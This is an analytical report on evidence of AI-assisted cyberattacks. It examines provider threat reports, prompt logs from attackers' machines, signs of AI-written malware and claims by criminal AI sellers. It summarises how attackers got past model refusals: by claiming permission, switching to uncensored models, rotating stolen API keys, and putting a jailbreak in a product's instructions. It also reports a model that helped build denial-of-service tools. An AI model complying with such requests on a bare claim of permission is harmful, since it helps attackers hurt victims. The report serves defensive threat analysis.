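| GTG-1002 (2025) | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations | "A handful" of intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies, probably the state group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations | Mail from at least eight, and other thefts |
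| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Three examples |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations | At least 14 |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in one four-day campaign | No total |

Success rates worked out from these figures, such as a third for the hacktivist, would be unreliable because the word "targets" covers different things. The figure for GTG-20006 includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning. But Anthropic also says the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies alone, so a scan may not always have counted as targeting. GTG-10007 may also have made more break-ins than the three given as examples.

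GTG-10007 also shows that experimental and operational use can occur in the same set of accounts. Its members used Claude in a research programme to search security products for unknown flaws, and they confirmed several on copies in their own laboratory. If they had stopped there, the work would have been experimental under the definition of operational use, and security researchers do similar work legally. In a separate workflow, however, the group tried to exploit the same families of appliances at government organisations in several countries. The two activities differ in a log only by the addresses the commands targeted.

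The methods from the 2025 case had spread by then. Anthropic says that every class of attacker it investigated now uses a similar operating model, and that public frameworks such as PentAGI provide much of it to anyone who downloads them. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and had AI do the work. None of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders.

Anthropic tries to measure what it calls uplift, meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, by looking at speed, scale and depth. In one case linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, an intruder went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. That is fast, but there is no attack without AI to compare it with, so Anthropic's uplift figures are informed judgements rather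 than measurements.

It also warns that the most autonomous attacks aren't necessarily the most harmful. People directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. This seems to clash with Anthropic's earlier study of 832 banned accounts, which found that orchestration now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Both findings could hold if orchestration mainly increases the number of victims one person can reach, while the damage to each victim depends on what the attacker finds on that victim's systems.

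### When the account belongs to a victim

Stolen account keys make it harder to tell who typed a prompt. According to Anthropic, the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys that other customers had exposed. The hacktivist's tool switched between keys so that malicious requests blended in with the real owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

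When an attacker uses a stolen key, the logs first lead investigators to an innocent company. They have to notice that the account's behaviour has changed, then separate the thief's requests from the company's. If the thief alternates between keys from several providers, each provider would hold only some of the prompts. Closing the account doesn't keep the thief out, because they will move to the next stolen key.

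### Logs on the attacker's own machine

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a study in which Cisco's Talos group collected prompt logs from attackers' computers. Applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on users' machines. According to Biasini, researchers could get the logs because attackers make mistakes.

CloudSEK, a security company, gives an example of such a mistake, in which an attacker left the files on a staging server open to anyone without a password. The server held well over a hundred thousand files, including transcripts of sessions with AI agents, a folder for each target, and stolen credentials. The request, the tool and the stolen data were all on one disk, whereas Google and Mandiant need two sets of records to connect a prompt with a theft.

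From 20 to 23 July, the attacker was using that server to sort private keys to stolen cryptocurrency wallets. From 25 to 28 July, the attacker was writing a research paper and a project on using a blockchain for command and control. An analyst with only the last few days of transcripts could have mistaken the attacker for a researcher.

The DFIR Report (2026), a publication by incident responders, examined another exposed server, from an AI-assisted operation that seemed able to scan millions of machines. The server's logs indicated more than 900 confirmed compromises. The attacker's own software recorded that number, so some of the doubt about Claude's claims applies to it too. But the server also held large amounts of harvested credentials, along with scripts suggesting that the attacker was testing which credentials were worth using.

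The Talos logs show three kinds of use. Some people had AI write malicious code, some used it to run criminal operations at a larger scale, and many used it to look for software flaws, either for research or for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws. The study's summary doesn't give the number of actors or the share of logs that led to attacks, so these categories describe what people wanted from the model but don't measure what they did with it.

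The bug-bounty group is the hardest to classify, because reporting a flaw for a reward is legal. But Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker could have used the same prompts for both the legal reports and the crimes.

Biasini reports that the models' refusals gave little protection. Attackers mostly just said they had permission, and the model complied. When a model resisted one attacker's request, the attacker switched to an uncensored version and completed the task. In the first provider's logs, this would look like a successful refusal. Another model helped someone build tools for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and objected only afterwards.

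Talos and Anthropic disagree about how much skill still matters. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Biasini, of Talos, found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined the result. Novices produced working malicious programs that did little and that they struggled to improve, while experts built complex tools.

How each company chose its cases may explain much of this. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so a novice who produced something useless would be unlikely to appear. Talos took what it found on attackers' machines, including poor work. Anthropic's cases are also less clear than its heading, because the two undergraduates in GTG-10007 were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company. On this evidence, AI lets one capable person do a team's work, but there is less support for the claim that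 it turns anyone into a capable attacker.

The Talos method has its own bias, since careful attackers delete their logs or never expose their machines. But unlike an AI company's records, a single computer can hold logs from several providers and from models that no provider monitors.

### Six hours from prompt to theft

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next tracker on 8 September 2026. Its main case is the six-hour credential theft described earlier. The news site CyberInsider reports that the attack took place in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built the operation there. The AI agents followed playbooks stored as text files and changed internet addresses without waiting for a person. They took thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

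The evidence for this case came mainly from the first victim. Mandiant's investigators traced the campaign, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker had set up the agents inside a victim's cloud, so responders there could probably study the attacker's workspace as well as the damage. This setup also meant the malicious traffic came from the victim's legitimate addresses, which made it harder for the other targets to notice.

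That is good evidence that the attack happened and that AI agents ran much of it. Three details are less certain.

- **What the six hours cover.** Google's sentence, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, has the attacker planning, building and executing the campaign in that time. CyberInsider says "build and launch", which would allow the theft to continue afterwards. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) puts the whole haul inside the six hours.
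- **Who did it.** SecurityWeek names TeamPCP, a group that Google tracks as UNC6780 and that has attacked open-source software suppliers since March 2026. SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News describe only a financially motivated attacker.
- **What the credentials were worth.** Thousands of credentials are not thousands of victims, since one company can lose hundreds. None of these accounts gives the share that still worked or that the thief used.

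The attacker also started with access to a cloud network and a set of prepared instructions, and the six hours may not include the time it took to get them. Even so, thousands of credentials are a real result, and Google's point was about the agents' speed and independence, since the techniques were familiar.

CyberInsider describes two other cases from the same tracker. Google found an exposed command-and-control server running Recon, a reconnaissance platform that used AI agents. Recon later appeared as a working dashboard that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. It handled real stolen data, which is evidence of operational use. A Chinese espionage group got no further than trying to build an agent that would study a target and decide what to do next, so its project was experimental even though the group worked for a state.

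### What providers don't see and don't publish

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude, though it argued that its case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models. That may be true, but Anthropic can't confirm it from its own logs. According to Otto, exploit_agent combines leading commercial models with models its operators host themselves. Requests to self-hosted models don't appear in any AI company's logs, so if attackers move their riskiest work to such models, providers could see misuse fall while attacks increase.

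Providers also can't see what happens in an operation after it leaves the chat. Anthropic says this of influence campaigns, and relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened next. A similar limit applies to malware that a person writes with Claude and then runs from another machine. Logs are much better evidence when the agent itself runs the commands, because the target's address and replies pass through the provider.

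An account gets into the logs that analysts read only if somebody notices it. Anthropic identified the 832 banned accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Of these, 67.3%, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This percentage can't be applied to attackers in general, because safeguards recognise a request for malware more easily than a request for an email address, and accounts that looked harmless enough to escape a ban are not counted. The 67.3% also includes accounts whose users asked for tools, whether or not they used them on anyone.

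Companies select again when they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Such cases are good evidence of what attackers can do with AI but poor evidence of what they usually do. An average success rate calculated from them would reflect attackers who did unusually well. The cases also don't show what attackers could do with Anthropic's strongest models, because the company found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models, which have extra safeguards.

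Companies also gain from looking vigilant. The American broadcaster WDBO reports that Anthropic published its September findings while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. The resignation can hardly explain a long report on eight months of investigations, though it could have affected the timing. Reporting foiled spies can make a company look responsible and its product powerful, but companies also have a reason not to publish, because such reports show investors and regulators that spies and criminals have been using the product.

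These motives are a reason to trust a company's adjectives and its choice of cases less than its checkable details. A wrong internet address would embarrass the company as soon as another defender searched for it. Nobody outside can test a phrase such as "fundamental shift", so the company risks very little by using one.

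## How can analysts tell that AI wrote a piece of malware?

Prompt logs show what an attacker asked a model to do, but most investigators never see them. They have a script or program from a real attack and no record of how the attacker got it, so they have to judge from the code what part AI played.

### Signs of a model, and what else explains them

Code from language models often has features that working criminals have little reason to add. The first two columns below follow the security companies' arguments, and the third gives other explanations an analyst would have to rule out.

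| Sign | Why it suggests a model | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial-style comments | Models explain code to the person who asked for it | Code from a tutorial or open-source project, whose authors write for readers |
| An invented severity score | Models add plausible details that nobody requested | The author's own estimate |
| A placeholder name left in place | The attacker ran the code without reading it | A template from a forum or manual, pasted just as carelessly |
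| Needless fallbacks | A model asked for reliable code may include every method | A script that several people extended, or that has to run on many networks |
| Emoji, coloured text and neat reports | Models decorate output without being asked | Hobbyists and administrators like them too |
| Unused or repeated functions | Models join fragments without tidying up | A beginner's pasting, unfinished work, or deliberate filler, as in CANFAIL |
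| A call to a software library that doesn't exist | Models make up names | A private library, or a beginner's misunderstanding |
| Traces of a code-generating service | The service's name is in the code | Code copied from somebody else who used the service |

None of the companies in the cases below published how often these features occur in malware that people wrote, so analysts have to judge how much weight to give them, as they do with signs of research and testing.

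Copying is often the hardest alternative to rule out, because an attacker who pastes a script from a website didn't write it either, and that script may itself have come from a model. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over changes to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that AI code was already a substantial part of new code, especially in tests and routine connecting code. An attacker who copies code from GitHub can therefore pick up a model's style without using a model.

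Some analysts are more confident. In an interview with the security company Expel (2026), Marcus Hutchins said that "no sane developer" puts emoji in code, and that he had identified the exact model behind a state-backed group's malware from the code alone. That may be possible, because models differ in style, but he gave no figures for how often such guesses are right.

### The exploit that Google attributed to AI

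In May 2026, Google attributed to AI a Python exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular open-source administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not think the attackers had used Gemini, so it had no logs to rely on. It instead cited the script's many explanatory notes, a "hallucinated" severity score, and a textbook layout with detailed help menus and neatly organised colour settings.

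The score is the most interesting of these signs. Official scores normally accompany a public report of a flaw, and the tool's maker did not know about this one, so either a person must have estimated the number or a model must have invented it. Security researchers often estimate a score when they write up a flaw. Google did not publish the number or explain how it ruled out a human estimate. Help menus and coloured text are weaker signs, because testers who share exploit scripts often include both.

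Google had high confidence that AI was used both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script's style is evidence only for the writing. For the discovery, Google relied on the kind of flaw, a logic error in which the developer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's security check. Current models are good at noticing such contradictions, while conventional scanners look for other kinds of error. But people who review code also find logic errors, so one of the criminals could have found this one and then asked a model to write the script.

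On the Admiralty scale, an analyst might give a B2 ("probably true") to the claim that a model helped write the script and a B3 ("possibly true") to the claim that it helped find the flaw. Google may have better evidence that it chose not to publish.

### COINBAIT and the name of a tool

The evidence is better for COINBAIT, the phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange, because it includes the name of a specific product. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the kit loaded images from the servers of Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, and contained a software component with "Lovable" in its name. A developer working by hand would have little reason to use that component name.

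The image hosting is weaker evidence by itself. Google noted that traffic to a trusted service is more likely to get through security filters, which would be reason enough to keep images there. Google also cited the kit's complex structure and detailed log messages, but many professional web developers produce both.

The traces show that somebody used Lovable, but not necessarily the people who sent the phishing messages. Google saw some evidence that COINBAIT may be a service that several groups use. If so, most of its users may not have used Lovable themselves. An analyst counting AI-written malware would include every attack that used the kit, while one counting attackers who use AI might include only the kit's developer.

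Google wrote that AI tools had "likely" sped up the kit's construction, which sounds less certain than its "high confidence" about the exploit. But the published evidence is stronger for the kit, because a product's name is harder to explain away than a tidy layout.

### The script from the Huntress intrusion

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes a real intrusion on 3 June 2026. The attacker used stolen credentials to log in to a Windows server, and within minutes ran a script that mapped the organisation's Active Directory, the database of users and computers on a Windows network. Huntress, a security company, rebuilt the script from the server's logs and called it "undeniably AI-generated". It gave four main reasons:

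- The title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that someone had pasted errors back into a chatbot until the script worked.
- The script had five ways to find the network's main server, where Huntress thought a person would choose one or two.
- One of those five was an example server name that the attacker had never replaced.
- The script printed in several colours and finished with a formatted web page summarising what it had collected.

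The authors admitted that they like colourful output themselves. Administrators also write scripts that list users and computers and produce a neat report, so the report could come from an ordinary inventory tool found on the web. The placeholder and the extra methods are in the same block of code, so they shouldn't count as two independent signs. The file was called Untitled1.ps1, the default name in a Windows script editor, which suggests the attacker pasted the code into the editor and saved it. That code could equally have come from a chatbot or a web page.

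The title more strongly suggests a chatbot, although people who share scripts online also promise that their scripts work. Together, the signs make it likely that a model wrote the script. It is less clear that this attacker prompted the model rather than finding the script somewhere, and "undeniably" is too strong for either claim.

Summaries tend to leave out analysts' doubts about whether AI wrote the malware. Mascellino (2026), in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*, opens by stating as fact that an AI assistant wrote the script. He also reports that a human coder would pick one method of finding the server, although Huntress had allowed that one might use two.

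Even if a model wrote the script, it may not have changed the attack much. Huntress wrote that the attack followed a familiar pattern. About half an hour after the script ran, the attacker brought in a legitimate tool for copying files to cloud storage, and later a known tool for finding shared folders. Ready-made programs for mapping Active Directory also exist. The likeliest gain from AI was a file that no antivirus company had seen before, so scanners couldn't match it to known malware.

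### FunkSec and the speed of its builds

The ransomware gang FunkSec claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) makes the earliest detailed argument that AI helped the gang. The gang's public scripts had long comments in perfect English, though its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. Check Point saw similar patterns in ransomware source code that its author had apparently uploaded to VirusTotal.

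Comparing the code comments with the author's own writing gives better evidence than the comments alone. Copied code could also produce a mismatch in language, but this is less likely if the comments describe functions specific to FunkSec. Bitdefender, another security company, also relied on this mismatch.

Check Point's other evidence is more mixed. The gang published messages that linked its ransomware to AI, but Check Point thought the gang had probably given a model the source code and posted the reply. That would show only that a model described the program. The compiled program was also oddly repetitive, calling one folder-encryption function from five places. An inexperienced programmer might do the same, and Check Point thought the author was inexperienced.

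The signs of AI use listed in Kaspersky's *Inside FunkSec* (2025) include a placeholder comment where a real check should go, commands for different operating systems that don't fit together, and functions that the program never uses. The placeholder is a fairly good sign that a model wrote the code, since chatbots often leave such gaps for the user to fill, but it could also be a programmer's reminder.

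Unit 42 thought that seven builds in six days suggested help from a model. This is the weakest of the arguments, because a build is only the output of a compiler, which a programmer may run dozens of times in a day. The builds had several project names, including "Funksec" and "Darkzone", but changing a name takes seconds. This speed would be good evidence if each build contained a lot of new, working code, but Unit 42 didn't report how much the builds differed.

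The companies' judgements also don't count as separate confirmations. Unit 42's list of hashes has eight FunkSec files, one more than its text mentions, and all eight are also on Check Point's list of nine. Unit 42 also cited earlier researchers' view that a model had partly written the ransomware. AI probably helped the gang write code, but the main evidence is still the comments in that code, and nobody has shown how much of the program came from a model.

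### How well trained detectors do

Researchers have measured how often detectors trained on large amounts of code are wrong, but these detectors may not be more reliable than an analyst with a list of signs of AI authorship.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most careful tests in *From Tokens to Files*. They trained one version of a small code model on human-written files and another on files written by recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Their detector compares the probabilities the two versions assign to each token in a new file. If the version trained on AI-written files assigns higher probabilities on average, the file looks AI-written.

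At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written files, the best detector variants caught about 48% of files containing AI code. They did well when a model had written the whole file, but poorly when it had only filled gaps in human code. If an attacker asked a chatbot to repair part of an old program, the resulting file would be in the harder group.

Detection relied heavily on comments. A simpler variant caught 47% of the AI files with comments included, 21% without them and 6% when it scored only the code itself. A criminal can therefore remove much of the evidence by deleting the comments. Compiling a program also removes them, along with much of the code's style.

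The detector also wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, when few programmers used AI to write code. But the false positive rate for the worst programming language was about ten times the overall rate. Malware scripts are often written in PowerShell or Windows batch, and the published tests don't show how well such a detector would work on malware in those languages. Xu and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on real-world performance.

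Other detectors do worse on unfamiliar code. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three dedicated detectors on 18 human solutions to programming problems and 126 AI ones. Two of them, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled almost every program as AI. They scored 50% accuracy on code from every AI tool because each comparison had equal numbers of human and AI programs.

Djire interprets this as detectors becoming obsolete as models improve, but the test doesn't quite show that, because its AI programs come from a dataset published in early 2024, around the time of the detectors. The test does show that good results on one collection of code may not carry over to another. General-purpose models did better in some cases. GPT-5-mini was right between 76% and 96% of the time when simply asked, but Gemini 3 was right only 8% of the time on code from one tool. All of these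 figures are rough because the test used just 18 human programs.

Three collections of test code support the same caution:

- *MultiAIGCD* (2025) tested detectors on code from a model left out of their training. They did best on GPT-4o's code and worst on code from Llama and o3-mini.
- *Droid* (2025) found that two detectors caught most AI code that had been disguised, but had trouble recognising human code.
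- *AICD Bench* (2026) criticises earlier tests for changing only one thing at a time, such as the programming language or the model, when a detector in real use would face several changes at once.

Malware analysts face all of these problems because attackers change models and disguise their code, and most of the files they scan may have nothing to do with AI.

### What Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files can show

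Between February 2025 and February 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf searched several malware repositories using its AI-focused rules and found 22,331 matching files. It wrote the rules in YARA, a language for describing patterns that a scanner looks for in files.

| What the rules look for | Share |
|---|---|
| Emoji in batch scripts or other code (two rules) | 39% |
| AI-style Python packed into a program | 18% |
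| Runtime AI calls or AI account keys (two rules) | 15% |
| Leftover chatbot text, or more comments than code (two rules) | 10% |
| Three narrower types of malware | 8% |

The listed shares add up to 90%, and Arctic Wolf doesn't explain the rest or say whether one file can match several rules. A match means only that a file contains a pattern Arctic Wolf associates with AI. The largest group depends on emoji, which Hutchins would accept as a sign of AI, but a hobbyist could also add them to a script by hand. The rules for runtime AI calls and keys detect programs that use AI, which a person could have written.

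Some patterns are much stronger evidence of AI authorship. When DeepSeek's chatbot searches the web, it inserts numbered citation markers into its answers, and Arctic Wolf found these markers inside malware code. A person is unlikely to type them by hand. But Arctic Wolf doesn't report how many files contained them, so readers can't tell how many of its matches relied on these markers and how many on weaker signs such as emoji.

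Analysts examined 92 of the files by hand, about 0.4%. They chose these files to cover different scripting languages, new behaviour and clues to authorship, so even if all 92 were correct matches, that wouldn't give an error rate for the rest. Arctic Wolf's own table of malware families raises doubts about some matches. It lists the AI's role in one loader as "third-party obfuscation tooling", which needn't involve AI, and describes another family as a tool for professional testers.

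Arctic Wolf also found that antivirus products with known signatures had missed 39% of the files, and took this as a sign of new or evasive malware. Some of the missed files could instead be harmless scripts with emoji in them, which antivirus products should not flag. Public repositories such as VirusTotal hold many harmless files.

The company links the growth in matches to DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025. Matches rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March. But the count starts after the release, so it has no earlier months for comparison, and the low first month may reflect when collection began.

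The biggest gap is the false-positive rate, the share of human-written files that the rules flag by mistake. Arctic Wolf gives neither this rate nor the number of files it scanned. A rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million human-written files would produce 10,000 false matches, almost half of Arctic Wolf's total.

The count could also be far too low. A model will write code without comments or emoji if the user asks, and an attacker can remove them afterwards. Clean AI-written code leaves nothing for these rules to match. With invented figures, two very different situations produce nearly the same count:

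| | Many AI-written files | Few AI-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Files scanned | 10 million | 10 million |
| AI-written malware among them | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct matches, if the rules catch 25% | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| False matches | About 9,950 | About 19,980 |
| Total matches | About 22,450 | About 22,480 |

The true number is more than twice the count in the first case and less than half of it in the second. An analyst can't tell from the total alone which case is closer to the truth.

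Missed files also skew estimates of who uses AI. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of its files, or roughly 310, to known groups, and concluded that most came from unknown or less skilled authors. But rules based on emoji and leftover chatbot text are best at catching careless authors. A professional group that removes these traces would rarely appear in the results, no matter how much of the code a model wrote.

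## How far can sellers on criminal forums be believed?

Sellers on criminal forums state openly that their products use AI, so an analyst reading their adverts does not need to look for signs of it such as emoji or leftover comments, but must decide whether to believe the sellers. An advert for a criminal chatbot shows only that somebody hopes to make money, though security companies and journalists often treat it as a sign that criminals have adopted AI. The product may not exist or may not work, and even a satisfied buyer may never use it on a victim.

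### How the market works

Sellers post on forums such as Hack Forums, BreachForums and the mostly Russian-speaking XSS, on marketplaces reached through the anonymity network Tor, and on the messaging service Telegram. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, collected 13,353 listings from nine forums and marketplaces in 2022 and 2023 and found 25 adverts for 14 AI services. A typical advert gave a price, a list of features, contact details and screenshots of the chatbot answering criminal requests. Subscriptions were the most popular pricing model. By November 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, many developers also offered a free version with advertising and charged extra for features such as image generation.

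Cheated buyers can't go to the police, so forums have their own protections. In escrow, a trusted third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Members also review sellers, sometimes after receiving a free trial known as a vouch copy, and some forums have an arbitration section for complaints.

These protections work poorly for AI services. Lin's team paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT through the sellers' websites, which promised to email access after payment, but received nothing. Paying a website directly bypasses the forum's escrow, although DXC's *FraudGPT AI chatbot now for sale* lists round-the-clock escrow among FraudGPT's features. Escrow also works better for a file delivered once than for a subscription, which may stop working a month later.

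A seller's reputation may have nothing to do with AI. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a forum member called Snow, who had earned more than 600 positive reactions over four years before announcing a platform that would use machine learning to sort stolen company data. Those reactions can't be reviews of the new platform. Sophos also saw two newcomers offer cheap access to commercial models and quickly win endorsements from other accounts. The endorsements may have been honest, but a seller can also write them from a second account.

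### Why exaggeration pays

A buyer can't judge a chatbot before using it, and asking too many questions looks suspicious. The seller of a service called DarkBERT refused to deal with Lin's team after they asked what it could do and how well it performed.

Suppose a good criminal chatbot is worth $200 a month to a buyer and costs its seller $150 a month to run (these figures are invented). If buyers think half of all offers are fake, a cautious buyer will pay no more than about $100. An honest seller loses money at that price, while a fraudster who runs nothing keeps all of it. Sellers who deliver a product therefore have to keep their costs down, and the cheapest way is to resell someone else's model under a new name.

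The AI label also helps sellers stand out. In April 2026, a seller called NightRaider advertised a version of Cobalt Strike updated to connect to Claude. Cobalt Strike is a long-established tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use. Sophos thought the update mainly added convenience and automation to familiar techniques, although it had not tested the product. Under the Admiralty code, the ratings for most sellers' claims about their own products would start with D ("not usually reliable") or E ("unreliable").

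### Xanthorox, from the advert to Google's accounts

Xanthorox, an AI tool for cybercrime, shows how far a seller's claims can spread before anyone checks them. Its developer announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and advertised it on darknet forums in February 2025, according to TrendAI's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, a hands-on test from the security company Trend Micro. The seller promised five custom-built models that didn't depend on ChatGPT or Claude and needed no jailbreaks, which are instructions that get a model to ignore its safety rules, according to SC Media's *AI tool for cybercrime claims advanced capabilities without jailbreaks*.

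SC Media attributed these claims to the developer, but eSecurity Planet's *Xanthorox AI* repeated some of them as fact and said that everything ran on private servers that defenders would struggle to shut down. It also quoted the seller's boast, "We built our own models, our own stack, and our own rules." The product was less secretive than this suggests, since the developer had a public GitHub page, according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*.

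TrendAI questioned the chatbot and asked it to do typical criminal tasks. The web version cost $300 a month. A more expensive version, Agentex, was supposed to turn a plain-language request into a finished malicious program, but TrendAI could not test it.

| What the seller promised | What TrendAI or Google found |
|---|---|
| Custom-built models | Gemini and other commercial products, combined with open-source tools |
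| The seller's own servers | Probably true only of the website that buyers see |
| No jailbreak | The chatbot's standing instructions contained one |
| Internet search | The option returned an error |
| Malicious code | Two well-written programs that did what TrendAI asked |
| Privacy for buyers | Unverifiable, and some requests must have gone to Google |

When TrendAI asked the chatbot which model it was, it repeatedly answered Gemini Pro. That is weak evidence by itself, because models often get such details wrong and a seller can tell a model what to answer. The jailbreak is better evidence against the seller, who would have had little reason to write one for a model trained from the start to have no restrictions. But it doesn't identify the model, since some freely downloadable models also have safety training.

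Google confirmed to TrendAI that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in breach of its rules. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. The developer had connected these products to four open-source tools, including HexStrike, the testing framework that attackers have used against real targets. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified.

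The false claim about privacy was probably the most serious for buyers, who were paying $300 a month partly to keep their requests away from companies like Google. If the developer had told the truth, a careful criminal might have bought something else.

Xanthorox was a real product with a working coding feature, but the published evidence doesn't show operational use. Neither TrendAI nor Google describes a victim of anyone who used it. Google's action may not have ended the service, because a seller who loses one company's model can switch to another. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) still showed Xanthorox's website and prices.

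### WormGPT and FraudGPT

WormGPT was the first of these chatbots to become famous. Its developer discussed it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and began selling it around June, according to DarkOwl's *How Cyber Criminals Exploit AI Large Language Models like ChatGPT*. It ran on GPT-J, a 2021 model that anyone could download.

Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to two WormGPT cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and valued them at $28,325. That total is almost certainly too high, because the study values 0.24 bitcoin at $26,783, when a whole bitcoin cost between $25,000 and $30,000 that summer. It appears to have added the price of one bitcoin to the price of one ether, the other currency buyers used. Multiplying each price by the amount paid gives about $10,000, or roughly $120 per payment, which fits the advertised price of €109 a month.

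Some of the 84 payments may have come from researchers, since Lin's team paid too. At least the last payment arrived after the developer closed WormGPT in August 2023, and the sales website was still online in June 2024.

Forum members soon had a low opinion of such tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a closing statement, reworded to protect its writers, from people who said they had developed a much-reported criminal chatbot. They admitted it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results from the same GPT-J model. The paper withholds the chatbot's name, but the details fit WormGPT. Marcus Hutchins, in the Expel interview, compared using WormGPT to painting a house with a toothbrush, but he didn't say which version he had tried.

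FraudGPT's seller may have had nothing to deliver. Tech Newsday's *FraudGPT tool launches on dark web* reported a price of $200 a month and more than 3,000 "confirmed sales", a figure that came from the seller. That is about 36 times the number of payments that Lin's team traced to WormGPT. WormGPT may have received payments at other addresses, but 3,000 sales at $200 would have brought FraudGPT's seller at least $600,000.

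Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes an attempt to buy access to FraudGPT. After a long negotiation on Telegram, the seller gave Talos a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for software that would break into FraudGPT's login page. Several other buyers told Talos that the same seller had cheated them. DarkOwl had already found an XSS member warning others off FraudGPT in August 2023. It also found the FraudGPT seller offering access to WormGPT.

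The seller's demonstration video shows FraudGPT writing code for a fake bank page, but a general-purpose chatbot could have produced that code. LevelBlue, a security company that analysed the video, also found adverts with different prices and could not rule out imitators.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Both names outlived the original products. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found a copycat WormGPT on sale for $15 or $50 a month. Rapid7 reports that recent versions share no code with the original and many pass requests to commercial or open models such as Grok and Mixtral.

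Rapid7 also calls FraudGPT a lasting staple of the underground economy, which is hard to reconcile with what Talos and Lin's team found. Later sellers may have attached the name to a working service, since Rapid7 describes today's FraudGPT as a thin layer over jailbroken commercial models. But Rapid7 published a picture of the website and did not report buying or testing the service. The evidence that the original seller cheated people is much stronger than the evidence that anyone now delivers a good product under that name.

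Google thought the market had "matured" in 2025 because sellers were offering tools that covered several stages of an attack. Rapid7 still found it volatile and full of short-lived brands in mid-2026. Both can be true, because a market can gain sellers and features without any one seller becoming more honest. The seller of MessiahGPT, for example, promises ransomware, phishing kits and help with stolen data in a single service. eSecurity Planet's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* found it advertised on BreachForums, Telegram and its own website, which is evidence of organised marketing but not of a working service.

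Google found that sellers advertised almost every notable tool on the forums as able to help with phishing. This is good evidence of what sellers think buyers want. The claim is also one of the easier ones to believe, because general-purpose models write fluent emails in many languages and a request for an email can look innocent. But Google counted claims in adverts, so its finding doesn't show how many phishing emails these tools wrote.

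### What each check proves

Analysts can test a seller's claims in several ways, and each gives a different kind of answer.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or try the product | Whether the seller delivers, and what that version does | Whether buyers have used it on victims |
| Trace the model behind it | Who built the model, and which company could cut it off | Whether the product is useful |
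| Read buyers' complaints | That some buyers say the seller cheated them | Whether a rival wrote the complaint |
| Compare adverts with incidents | That the tool reached a victim | Whether it was used in attacks that nobody linked to it |

Buying a service is the most direct way to test a seller's claims, but it is slow and sellers may refuse. Lin's team obtained nine of the 14 services, seven by purchase and two as vouch copies. They asked the services for malicious code and tested it. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of the study, reports that 22 of the programs written to attack a call-centre system compiled, but none of them succeeded. Of 39 programs tested on a practice website with deliberate flaws, seven launched a successful attack, though not the one the researchers had asked for. The models behind these services date from 2023 or earlier, so the failures are a poor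 guide to what a similar service could do now.

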